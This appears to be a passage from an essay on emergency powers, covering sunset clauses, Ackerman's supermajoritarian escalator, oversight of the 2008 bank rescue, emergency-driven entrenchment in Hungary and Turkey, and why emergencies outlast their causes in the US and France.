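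The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon, on December 7, failed because most of his party boycotted the vote. A week later it impeached him with 204 votes, four more than it needed, according to JURIST's *South Korea parliament approves impeachment motion against President Yoon Suk-yeol* (2024). The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

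### Two laws with expiry dates

Emergency powers with a sunset clause expire without legislators having to act. The USA PATRIOT Act and Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 both had sunset clauses, although both were passed quickly. Hungary's pandemic law, passed in the same month as the British act, had no end date.

The PATRIOT Act passed in October 2001 by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. For those 14 powers, the sunset clause delayed normalization (emergency measures becoming ordinary law) by a little over four years.

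Congress kept an expiry date on the other two powers. One let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone under a single warrant. The other, section 215, let them demand business records. In February 2011 House leaders tried to renew both under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate but requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 277 to 148, seven votes short of that majority. Six days later the House passed the renewal under ordinary rules, 275 to 144. That May, Congress renewed the powers again hours before they expired, and President Obama, who was in France, had a machine sign the bill.

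When Congress renewed the powers, most of the public and probably many members of Congress did not know that the government had secretly interpreted section 215 as letting it collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed this in 2013. The powers were next due to expire on June 1, 2015, so the government needed a new law, and the programme's critics could demand changes in return. The powers lapsed for a day before Congress restored them without the mass collection of phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal. Congress had first granted them for about four years, and they had lasted more than eighteen.

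Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. The House of Commons debated and passed the bill, which was more than 300 pages long, in one day. Most of the Act's temporary powers would expire after two years. Every six months until then, the Commons had to vote on whether to keep them, and if it had voted against, ministers would have had to end them within 21 days.

These reviews were frequent but weak. In September 2020 MPs had 90 minutes to debate the powers before renewing them by 330 votes to 24. They renewed them again in March 2021 by 484 to 76, and agreed to the last renewal that October without a formal vote. MPs had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole, so an MP who objected to one power would have had to vote against sick pay and help for the health service as well. The reviews did push ministers to explain which powers they still wanted, and ministers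 dropped some early, including a power to detain people who might be infectious. By then, prosecutors had found that every charge they reviewed under that power had been wrongly brought.

The larger problem was that ministers imposed England's lockdowns mainly by regulations under a 1984 public health act, which the sunset clause and six-monthly votes in the Coronavirus Act 2020 did not cover. The first lockdown regulations took effect on March 26, 2020, but the Commons did not debate them until May 4, after ministers had amended them.

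Still, most of the Coronavirus Act's remaining temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022. The difference from the PATRIOT Act probably has more to do with the threats than with the drafting. People could see infections and deaths falling, but no one can show that the threat of terrorism has passed, and a legislator who lets a surveillance power lapse may be blamed for the next attack.

### Ackerman's supermajoritarian escalator

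If legislators tend to renew emergency powers out of caution, one answer is to make each renewal harder to win. Bruce Ackerman (2004), a law professor at Yale, proposed this for terrorism in *The Emergency Constitution*. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. After that, the emergency would end unless a majority of legislators voted to continue it for two or three months. Later extensions would last two months each and need 60% of the vote, then 70%, then 80%, a system he called the "supermajoritarian escalator".

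The table applies it to a 100-seat chamber in which every member votes and the governing party holds 55 seats. In this example, the first approval lasts two months.

| Period | Votes needed | Votes that can end it | Opposition votes the government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | None | – | – |
| First two months | 51 | 50 | 0 |
| Months 3 and 4 | 60 | 41 | 5 |
| Months 5 and 6 | 70 | 31 | 15 |
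| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 | 25 |

The government can start the emergency with its own members' votes but needs opposition votes to continue it after two months. Ackerman expects this to make officials behave better from the start, since an abuse in the first month could lose them votes in the third. Needing opposition votes should also stop the governing party from campaigning as the country's only protector, because the opposition will have voted for the emergency too. Legislators who care about civil liberties can support the emergency at first and then change sides without looking weak on terrorism. The government also could not let the emergency lapse and declare a new one the next day, because the majority required for a new declaration would fall only as gradually as it rose.

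Past votes give a rough idea of whether an escalator would work. The Senate renewed PATRIOT Act powers by 89 to 10 in 2006 and 86 to 12 in February 2011, so even the 80% requirement would not have stopped it. The House passed its version of the 2006 renewal by only 251 to 174, or 59%, which would have fallen short. Britain's first two renewals of the Coronavirus Act got 93% and 86% of the votes cast, but because many MPs did not vote, those majorities were only 51% and 74% of all 650 seats. An escalator would therefore be much stricter if it counted seats instead of votes. These comparisons are imperfect because legislators might vote differently if they knew that a minority could block renewal.

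Ackerman anticipates the objection that his elaborate system would encourage governments to declare more emergencies. He answers that serious attacks have become too frequent for a country to rely on judges, who may take decades to repair the damage from a bad precedent. This answer is reasonable for countries that now lack good rules, but less convincing for a country that already handles most threats with ordinary criminal law.

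An 80% requirement would also let 21 of 100 legislators end an emergency that the other 79 rightly think is necessary, or demand something unrelated in exchange for their votes. A government that failed to get 80% could ask a simple majority to pass similar powers as ordinary law. This loophole is large, because the PATRIOT Act was ordinary legislation. Ackerman wants courts to help enforce his system, but they would have to decide when an ordinary law in effect grants emergency powers.

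He also admits that the design suits occasional attacks and that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks were constant. The rapid succession of crises that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from an intelligence explosion might be closer to constant attack. An 80% requirement after six months would then either cut off powers that the government still needed or, if the danger was obvious to everyone, do little to restrain the government.

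### The two watchdogs of the 2008 rescue

Ackerman's escalator, which requires a larger legislative majority each time an emergency is renewed, gives a government a new reason to hide its mistakes, since it needs votes from opponents who would want to expose them. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, with immediate access to every document. The American bank rescue of 2008 tested two other kinds of oversight body at the same time.

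| | Special inspector general | Congressional Oversight Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | One person, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate | Five members, chosen by party leaders in Congress |
| Powers | Subpoenas, searches and arrests | Hearings and requests for information, but no subpoenas |
| Staff | More than 100 at its height | A few dozen |
| Reports | Audits, and quarterly reports to Congress | Monthly reports on the policy |
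| Closed | 2024 | April 2011 |

The first inspector general, Neil Barofsky, had prosecuted fraud for the Justice Department. One of his office's first big cases concerned Colonial Bank, which had applied for $553 million from the rescue fund. Investigators found that the bank held worthless mortgage assets because of a fraud at a mortgage lender that was one of its main customers. The government never paid the bank, and the lender's chairman, Lee Farkas, was sentenced to 30 years in prison. By the time the office closed, its investigations had sent about 300 people to prison. It counted roughly $11 billion in recoveries, much of it from joint cases with other agencies.

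Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, chaired the congressional panel for most of its existence. The panel asked whether the public was getting a fair deal, a question a criminal investigator might not ask. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for shares and other assets worth about $176 billion. That July it reported that small banks leaving the programme had bought back the government's rights to purchase their shares for only about two-thirds of what those rights were worth. The Treasury got prices closer to the panel's estimates in later sales, though rising markets and tougher bargaining may also have helped.

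The inspector general was more effective than the panel, mainly because he could compel people to produce evidence and did not need anyone's cooperation to act on it. His office also had several times the panel's staff and lasted long enough to finish slow fraud cases. The panel depended on publicity, and its members often split along party lines, which made its criticisms easier to dismiss. But it was better at challenging the terms of the rescue while they could still be changed. Neither body could make the Treasury follow its advice. Barofsky, the inspector general, resigned in 2011, complaining that officials had ignored his warnings about a failing programme for homeowners.

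Inspectors general also depend on the president tolerating them. In 2009 the Treasury asked the Justice Department whether it could supervise Barofsky, but withdrew the question after he objected. Congress created similar watchdogs for its pandemic spending in March 2020. When President Trump signed the law, he announced that he would not let the new inspector general report certain complaints to Congress without presidential supervision. The five-member oversight commission never had a chair, because the leaders of the two houses could not agree on one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge ruled eight months later that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

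## Recognising when an emergency is being used to entrench a government

Expiry dates and watchdogs work best on a government that wants to get through a crisis and return to normal, but a government can also use a crisis to make itself harder to remove. South Korea's president overreached suddenly and failed within hours. Executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on their power, is slower and more common. Declaring an emergency makes each step faster and easier to justify.

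An executive that has declared an emergency can often make law by decree, without first defending each measure in parliament. Some decrees deal with the danger, but others weaken people who could block or replace the government, such as judges, journalists or opposition mayors. The government then moves the measures most useful to it into ordinary law, or changes the constitution, while its critics still find it hard to organise. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney explain that emergencies appeal to elected leaders who want to look democratic because an emergency provides both new powers and a respectable argument for needing them.

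### Hungary

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. It wrote a new constitution and pushed out more than 200 judges by lowering their retirement age from 70 to 62. It did this without declaring an emergency, and it had already weakened the checks on Orbán by the time emergency rule began.

The first emergency was about migration. In September 2015, when thousands of people were crossing the border every day, Hungary's government declared a "state of crisis due to mass immigration". The law set numerical thresholds for such a crisis, including an average of 500 asylum applications a day over a month. The government was still renewing it years later, although the country registered only about 30 applications in all of 2023. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, criticises the government for keeping the crisis in force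 when the legal conditions no longer held.

The government gained much wider powers during the pandemic. It declared a "state of danger" on March 11, 2020. Under the constitution, its emergency decrees lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them. On March 30 parliament passed a law approving these extensions in advance for as long as the emergency lasted, with no end date. *An early balance of emergency measures*, by the election-observer network EPDE, notes that the same law made it a crime to spread falsehoods that could obstruct protective measures, with a sentence of up to five years in prison. This change to the criminal code was permanent.

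Hungary's state of danger ended on June 18, 2020, but parliament replaced it with a "medical crisis" that also let the government restrict people's activities by decree. Ministers said the end of the state of danger proved their critics wrong, but a second one began in November. The International Commission of Jurists' *A Facade of Legality* (2022) counts three states of danger by early 2022 and hundreds of decrees, many of which had become ordinary statutes. In May 2022, as the pandemic justification was running out, parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country. The government declared one over the war in Ukraine the same day. Parliament had also changed the rules on decrees, which, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023), then stayed in force automatically until the emergency ended.

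Fidesz could already pass any law it wanted, so Telex's *They announced the end of the special legal order five years ago* (2025) reasonably asks what the emergency gave Orbán that he did not already have. The emergency mainly let him make law quickly and without scrutiny. A decree can take effect the day after the cabinet agrees on it, before the opposition has seen a draft.

In a study of Hungary's emergency decrees, Horváth (2025) finds that the government issued more than 1,000 of them from March 2020 and used them to override parts of over 200 pieces of legislation. More than a hundred had no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war. Two examples show what these decrees could do:

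- In April 2020 the government made the site of a Samsung battery factory in Göd, a town with an opposition mayor, a special economic zone. The factory's local taxes then went to the county assembly, which Fidesz controlled.
- In February 2022, during a pay dispute with teachers, it required schools to provide so much of their normal service during a strike that striking lost most of its force. It cited the pandemic.

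Horváth found that roughly nine in ten decrees had at least some visible link to the danger. A government that is entrenching itself may also be dealing with a real crisis, which makes abuse harder to spot. Some decrees are hard to classify. In April 2020 the government halved state funding for political parties to help pay for the pandemic response. Fidesz lost the most money, but its rivals had fewer other sources of income.

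The pressure on courts continued to the end. In February 2026 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) complained that the government could now use executive action to take disputes away from the judges who would normally decide them.

Two months later, voters removed Orbán despite his six years of emergency powers. eucrim's *Hungary* (2026) records that Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats on April 12, and that Orbán conceded.

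The state of danger ended on May 14. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that at least 160 emergency decrees were still in force after the election and would have become invalid overnight. Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency until the end of May so that his own government could replace the decrees in an orderly way, but it refused. The new parliament therefore voted at its first sitting, on May 9, to turn emergency decrees into statutes, including fuel subsidies, limits on retailers' profit margins and a pause on loan repayments for some farmers. DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026) adds that simplified administrative procedures were kept in the same way. This is normalization, even though the new government had campaigned against Orbán's system. It was probably better than letting 160 rules lapse at once,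 but parliament had only days to examine them.

### Turkey

Turkey's state of emergency began with a real danger. On July 15, 2016, part of the army tried to overthrow the government, and about 250 people died. The government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, a former ally of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and declared a state of emergency on July 20. Parliament renewed it seven times, for three months each time, and it ended in July 2018.

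Erdoğan's government issued 32 emergency decree-laws in those two years. Many came with long lists naming public employees, who lost their jobs without a hearing. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024), an economic study of emergency rules around the world, puts the dismissals from public service at more than 100,000. Lührmann and Rooney (2019) reported that the government had fired more than 140,000 people, jailed over 40,000 and shut down 1,500 civil groups.

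The purge of judges started before the government declared the emergency. On July 16, the day after the coup attempt began, the board that disciplines judges suspended 2,745 of them. Officials cannot have investigated that many people overnight, so they must have had names ready. They said they had been tracking Gülen's network for years, which may well be true, but a list drawn up before the coup attempt cannot have been based on evidence of who took part in it.

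The remaining judges offered little resistance. In October 2016, when two of its members were in detention, Turkey's Constitutional Court abandoned its earlier rulings and decided that it had no power to review emergency decree-laws.

One decree from early 2017 shows how easily a government can slip a political change into emergency legislation. Along with provisions on matters such as winter tyres, it removed the election board's power to punish private broadcasters for biased campaign coverage, two months before a referendum on the constitution.

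Turkey held its constitutional referendum on April 16, 2017, while still under a state of emergency. The amendments abolished the post of prime minister, let the president issue decrees outside emergencies and gave him more influence over judicial appointments. They passed with 51.4% of the vote. International observers said the two sides had not campaigned on equal terms. With a margin that small, the emergency restrictions could have decided the result, though nobody can prove that they did.

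Turkey's state of emergency lapsed on July 19, 2018, ten days after Erdoğan was sworn in with his new powers. Within a week parliament passed a law that kept several emergency measures. For three years, officials could keep dismissing public employees over alleged links to terrorism, and police could hold some suspects for up to 12 days without charge. Provincial governors could bar people from entering or leaving certain areas for up to 15 days. So the formal end of an emergency is weak evidence that things are back to normal. By July 2018 Erdoğan needed the emergency much less, because the constitution and an ordinary statute now gave him much of the power it had provided.

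### How common abuse was during the pandemic

Hungary and Turkey are famous because their governments used emergencies to entrench themselves, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. The pandemic provides better evidence because nearly every government faced the same danger at about the same time.

V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy, tracked 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. It looked for seven kinds of violation:

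- discrimination
- breaches of rights that a state may never suspend
- abusive enforcement
- measures with no time limit
- limits on the legislature
- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

It combined these into an index from 0 (no violations) to 1. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) report each country's worst score over the fifteen months:

| Worst level of violations | Countries |
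|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Minor | 30 |
| Moderate | 57 |
| Major | 44 |

Forty-three countries (30%) had no violations or only minor ones. The other 101, including 35 democracies, had more serious violations. The most common serious problem was media restrictions, with 98 governments imposing major limits at some point. Moderate or major limits on legislatures were much less common, occurring in 39 countries.

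These figures make the pandemic look worse than it was in most places, because they record each country's worst quarter. Malawi had only minor violations for most of the period, mainly because some of its health measures had no time limit. It reached the moderate category when police beat a journalist who had asked to photograph them. That was a serious abuse, but very different from a government trying to stay in power. Violations also declined, and the number of countries with none doubled from 17 in the second quarter of 2020 to 34 a year later.

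Early in the pandemic, Lührmann and colleagues (2020) judged 48 countries to be at high risk of democratic decline. A year later, Kolvani and colleagues concluded that the worst fears had not come true, though many emergency measures still had no end date.

El Salvador was one of the exceptions. The courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele's arbitrary detentions under the COVID-19 rules, and he defied the rulings. In May 2021 his party took control of the legislature and immediately removed the judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements soon allowed presidents to run for a second consecutive term, which Bukele won in 2024.

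### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

The best-known statistical study is Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020; journal version 2021). They used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. Their 2019 article explains the method. They matched records of declared emergencies with 54 episodes in which V-Dem's experts judged that a democracy had substantially declined or collapsed, and controlled for factors such as wealth and inequality.

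The 75% is a relative increase. If 4 in 100 democracies would have started to decline without an emergency, it implies that 7 in 100 would under one, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The figure also depends on the details of the analysis, since it was 59% in the 2019 version. Both versions found an increase, but 54 episodes is a small sample, so the exact size of the effect is not very reliable.

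The larger problem is that emergencies and democratic decline could go together even if emergency powers did no harm themselves. A leader who already plans to take more power has a good reason to declare an emergency, and would probably weaken democracy without one. The crisis could also do the damage directly, in which case emergency powers matter less than they seem to. Huq's *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism hurts democracy mainly by helping the state build up its means of repression and encouraging a populist style of politics.

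Natural disasters offer a partial way around this, because leaders don't cause them. If emergency powers were harmful in themselves, emergencies declared after disasters should also be associated with democratic decline. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz found no such link in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, but did find one for emergencies declared over man-made domestic events, such as unrest. This fits the view that the leader's intentions or the political crisis cause much of the harm. But IGCC's *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, which covers nearly 100 democracies, finds that repeated natural disasters can cause backsliding, chiefly through emergency measures that become hard to reverse. Both findings may be right, since Peltz studied well-established democracies and the effect IGCC found is strongest where the state has little capacity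 to respond to public grievances.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt score constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. In *Emergencies* (2021), they applied these scores to natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They expected stronger powers to save lives, but for disasters affecting the same number of people, a constitution that granted every power on their list was associated with more than twice as many deaths as one that granted none.

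They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because whether the government had declared an emergency made no significant difference, and in most countries it must declare one before it can use the powers. They suggest that some governments use emergencies well while others abuse them, which would make the effect of a declaration hard to see in the average. Countries whose constitutions grant generous emergency powers may also tend to be bad at disaster relief for other reasons.

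Ninety-nine governments had declared emergencies over COVID-19 by May 10, 2020. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that governments were much more likely to declare an emergency if their constitutions gave them more extra power for doing so. They conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their own estimates show that more infections also made a declaration more likely. Governments that declared an emergency were no more likely than others to act against journalists. There is good evidence that governments respond to the powers their constitutions offer, but weaker evidence that they then misuse those powers, at least for the first few months of the pandemic.

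*State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding* (Tortolini, 2026) dates Turkey's decline from 2011 and argues that the emergency accelerated it. By 2014 the government had already tightened its control over the board that disciplines judges, so the intention came before the emergency. The emergency let the government act on that intention much faster, because dismissing 100,000 people in two years would have been very difficult if each had been entitled to a hearing first.

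The causal problem matters more to someone drafting a constitution than to a judge or voter trying to tell whether their government is entrenching itself. The drafter needs to know whether emergency powers cause harm, because limiting them would achieve little if they don't. The judge or voter can use a warning sign that is correlated with abuse even if it doesn't cause it.

### Five warning signs

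Checking only whether a government obeys the constitution misses too many cases of entrenchment. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024), a chapter of Bjørnskov and Voigt's book, identifies 115 of 853 declared emergencies as unlawful, or about 13%. Orbán rarely needed to break the constitution because his party could amend it. The cases suggest five signs that are more useful, and New Zealand is a good test of them because it used very wide powers during the pandemic and then gave them up.

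New Zealand declared a national emergency on March 25, 2020, and confined most people to their homes. Parliament stopped sitting for about a month, but a committee with an opposition majority, chaired by the leader of the opposition, questioned ministers in public. In May, Parliament rushed through a law giving ministers broad powers to issue health orders. Parliament removed most of those powers in late 2022, and the law expired two years later. Kolvani and colleagues name New Zealand among the countries with few or no violations.

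| Sign | Hungary | Turkey | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated decrees | More than 100 | Several, including one on winter tyres | No clear pattern |
| Changed election rules | Harder for small parties to run a national list | No penalties for biased broadcasters | Election moved by four weeks |
| Purges | Mostly before the emergencies | More than 100,000 public employees | None |
| Attacks on courts | Took disputes away from judges | Thousands of judges dismissed | Government lost a case and accepted it |
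| No end date | None in the March 2020 law | Three-month limits, renewed seven times | Law lapsed unless renewed every 90 days |

**Unrelated decrees** are the easiest sign to check, because anyone can read a decree and judge whether it relates to the danger. But governments can describe almost any measure as part of the recovery. In 2020 New Zealand passed a law to speed up planning approval for construction projects, which had little to do with the virus. Parliament passed it openly as an economic measure with its own expiry date, however, and it did not single out the government's opponents. An unrelated decree is much more worrying if it takes money from an opposition town than if it is about tyres.

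A change to election rules needs a closer look before it is treated as a warning. New Zealand postponed its 2020 election from September 19 to October 17 after a COVID-19 outbreak in Auckland. This was fairly harmless because the delay was short, the new date was fixed, and the opposition had asked for it, though a crude checklist would still count it as a warning. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that 80 elections were postponed worldwide between February 2020 and February 2022, while about twice as many went ahead on schedule. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date. Hungary's change in late 2020 was more suspicious. It required parties to field candidates in 71 of the 106 constituencies, up from 27, to run a national list. The new requirement had nothing to do with COVID-19 and hurt a divided opposition most.

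Purges and attacks on courts are probably the most reliable signs, because a health or security emergency seldom requires either. A coup attempt is harder to judge, since a government may have to remove officers and officials who took part. How many people it dismisses, and by what procedure, then matters more than whether it dismisses anyone. A government can suspend suspects on pay and give each a hearing, even if the hearings take a year.

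How leaders react when they lose in court is especially informative. In August 2020 a New Zealand court ruled that the first nine days of the stay-at-home order had been necessary but had no proper legal basis. The government accepted the ruling, whereas Bukele ignored his defeats and then got rid of the judges. This sign is only useful if judges are still willing to rule against the government, and in Turkey they mostly were not. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the executive.

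The lack of an end date is the weakest of the five signs, though it gets a lot of attention. Turkey's emergency always had an end date, which parliament kept postponing, and Hungary's most notorious law lasted less than three months without one. A better warning sign is a government finding a new reason for its powers when the old one runs out, as Hungary's did when it moved from the pandemic to the war. New Zealand's government also renewed its powers repeatedly, but for the same danger, and it dropped them as the danger fell.

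The list passes this test only after some adjustment, and one country that didn't abuse its emergency powers is a small sample. Signs taken from known abusers are bound to fit those abusers. They can also appear too late to help, as in Turkey, where the disciplinary board suspended more than 2,700 judges before the emergency had begun.

Hungary's new government shows another limit. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* reports that, after the election, Magyar called on the president, the chief prosecutor and every Constitutional Court judge linked to Fidesz to resign or face removal. OSW (2026) reports that his government then used its own two-thirds majority to change the constitution, partly to stop officials chosen under Orbán from obstructing it. This looks like a purge and an attack on a court, but there is a lot of truth in Magyar's defence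 that Orbán had filled these posts with loyalists. Whether Magyar is restoring the checks on government or capturing them for his own party depends on who gets the jobs next and whether the new judges ever rule against him.

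## Ending an emergency and giving the powers back

Many governments keep emergency powers long after the danger has passed, though most that use such powers are not trying to entrench themselves. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, ten days after militants took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but President Trump renewed the emergency on November 3, 2026. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), Trump gave two reasons for another year: relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. The first reason understates the hostility between them, since the United States was bombing Iran that year.

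### Why emergencies outlast their causes

Renewing an emergency is usually easier than ending it. An American president can renew one with a one-page notice, while Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to stop him. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, report that some experts consider the yearly renewal a formality. Before ending an emergency, officials have to work out which orders and regulations depend on it, so they have good reason to renew if they are unsure.

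Some emergencies outlast the measures taken under them. In March 2026, Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits, a month after the Supreme Court ruled that it could not support tariffs.

Agencies and companies also come to depend on the powers. The US Energy Department can order power stations to run in an emergency, and POWER, a trade magazine, counts more than 40 such orders and extensions since May 2025. Some keep plants open past their planned closing dates. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists November orders that run into February 2027. Each lasts about 90 days, but once a plant has stayed open for a year, its workers and the grid operator have made plans that rely on it, and closing it starts to look riskier than keeping it open.

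Ministers, like legislators, fear being blamed for the next attack, and a minister who keeps an unnecessary measure for five years will probably hear complaints only from civil liberties groups.

Finally, governments put old emergency powers to new uses. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control business with Germany and its allies. In the 1930s it extended the Act to peacetime emergencies, and presidents used it to stop people hoarding gold, impose Cold War sanctions and put a tariff on all imports. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 was supposed to narrow these powers, but a later president used it to impose tariffs too.

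### The American record

When Church and Mathias's Senate committee began work in 1973, four national emergencies were still in effect, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the bank crisis of 1933, Harry Truman one during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon the other two. These declarations kept the roughly 470 emergency provisions in the committee's 1973 report available to the president. Most banks had reopened within weeks in 1933, so Roosevelt's emergency had stayed in effect for about forty years after the crisis that prompted it.

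The National Emergencies Act ended all four, but presidents have since declared new ones faster than they have ended them. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to late June 2026. Between 47 and 53 were still in force, depending on how one counts orders that overlap with other emergencies. In August, Trump added another with *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), which restricts foreign equipment in the electricity grid. The current total is about fifty, up from 31 in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019) and 38 in February 2021 (Federation of American Scientists, 2021).

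That total makes American government look more abnormal than it is. Most of these emergencies are economic sanctions that block the property of particular people abroad. Casey and colleagues note that until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an emergency of this kind, and that it had often told presidents to impose sanctions this way. Declaring an emergency has become a legal formality for using an ordinary tool of foreign policy, and Congress has consented to this normalization.

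For a long time, presidents also made little use of the more drastic powers. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) finds surprisingly little abuse before 2019. Until then, apart from the economic emergencies, presidents had made only five declarations under the 1976 Act, all after sudden events such as September 11 and Hurricane Katrina. The Katrina declaration suspended a rule on construction wages, and President Bush revoked the declaration in under two months. The 2009 flu emergency seems to have lapsed because nobody renewed it.

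This restraint was a habit, not a legal limit, so it could disappear quickly. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts presidential orders that mention an emergency, excluding the economic ones. By that count, Trump issued about as many in the first year of his second term as any of his predecessors had in a whole presidency. He declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office and extended it a year later without further explanation. Diamond, who works at an environmental law centre, points out that the administration was blocking wind farms while claiming the country was short of energy.

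Ending a declaration also leaves the underlying statute in place for the next president to use. Biden ended the emergencies over the southern border and the International Criminal Court in 2021, and Trump declared both again in 2025. The grid emergency also had an earlier version from 2020, which nobody renewed. The new grid order lists the growth of data centres and AI among the reasons an attack on the grid would now do more harm, according to the law firm Barclay Damon.

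### France, 2015 to 2017

On November 13, 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. The French government declared a state of emergency that night, under a 1955 law written for the Algerian War. The interior minister could confine people to their homes, and prefects, who represent the state in each department, could order house searches. Neither needed a judge's approval. The emergency would have lapsed after 12 days, but the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend it for three months.

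In January 2016 Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the Assembly's monitoring of the emergency, concluded that it had already produced most of its benefit. Two weeks later he became justice minister in a government that later sought further extensions. The government's reasons kept changing, from the European football championship and the Tour de France in May to the coming elections in December.

On July 14, 2016, President Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week parliament had extended the emergency for another six months. The emergency had not prevented the attack, but no president could easily have let it lapse that week.

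Police also used the powers on people who had nothing to do with terrorism. They put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest around the 2015 Paris climate summit. Amnesty International counted 639 orders, issued by May 2017, that barred individuals from demonstrations. Most of the orders were aimed at protests against a labour law.

Parliament extended the emergency six times in all. It ended on November 1, 2017, two days after a new counter-terrorism law had moved milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law:

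| Power | During the emergency | Under the 2017 law |
|---|---|---|
| House searches | A prefect could order them | A judge must approve them first |
| Restricting a suspect | Confinement at home for up to 12 hours a day | Confinement to an area no smaller than their town, for up to a year |
| Closing places of worship | Until the emergency ended | For up to six months |

A fourth power lets prefects set up security zones around events. Parliament set all four powers to expire at the end of 2020, postponed the expiry, and made them permanent in July 2021. Turkey's 2018 law similarly carried over much harsher powers.

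Moving emergency powers into ordinary law was arguably better for the French than extending the state of emergency a seventh time. A judge now reviews each search request beforehand, and police have carried out far fewer searches. But the government no longer has to justify the powers to parliament every few months, and any powers granted in a future emergency would add to these.

### How a health order became border policy

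"Title 42" is the common name for a 1944 US public-health power that lets federal health officials keep people out of the country to stop a disease from spreading. In March 2020 the CDC used it to let border officers expel migrants at once, without hearing their asylum claims. The Associated Press later reported that the senior CDC doctor in charge of such orders had refused to support this one because he saw no valid health reason for it.

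Border officials expelled people more than 2.5 million times under the order, some of them repeatedly. President Biden criticised Trump's border policy but kept the order for more than a year, because ending it was likely to bring more arrivals than the border agencies could handle. In April 2022 the CDC decided that the order was no longer necessary and set it to end in May.

A federal judge in Louisiana blocked the CDC from ending the order. He ruled that the agency should have taken public comment first and that the good-cause exception did not excuse it from doing so. The CDC had imposed the order without waiting for comments, so it was harder to end than to impose. That October the Biden administration began using the order against Venezuelans as well.

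In December 2022 the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the order in place, at the request of states that feared a rise in migration. Justice Gorsuch wrote in dissent that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The order ended in May 2023, together with the public health emergency.

### The ratchet and two tests of it

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known general account of why emergency powers persist. He argued that government grows like a ratchet, expanding sharply in a crisis and shrinking afterwards, but never all the way back to where it would otherwise have been. In his account, the crisis leaves behind agencies, legal precedents and groups that benefit from them, and people get used to a larger state.

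Suppose government spending would have grown from 10% to 12% of the economy without a war. Instead, it rises to 40% during the war and then falls to 15%. Higgs's ratchet is the three-point difference between 12% and 15%. He cares even more about what the government has the authority to do, which is harder to measure than spending.

The end of the Second World War is a difficult case for a crude version of the thesis. Federal spending fell from over 40% of the American economy in 1944 to about 11% in 1948, only slightly above its 1940 level. The board that controlled factory production closed in November 1945. Price controls lasted longer, but by the autumn of 1946 farmers were keeping cattle off the market in protest and butchers had little to sell. President Truman lifted the controls on meat in October and nearly all the others in November.

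Higgs can reply that important wartime changes lasted. Only a minority of workers paid federal income tax before the war, but most did by 1945, and employers have deducted it from wages since 1943. The government also brought back wage and price controls during the Korean War and again under Nixon, with the wartime controls as a precedent.

The thesis is hard to refute because nobody can observe how large the government would have been without the war. The Cold War began almost immediately afterward and also affected spending. A supporter of the thesis can therefore count almost any remaining growth as confirmation.

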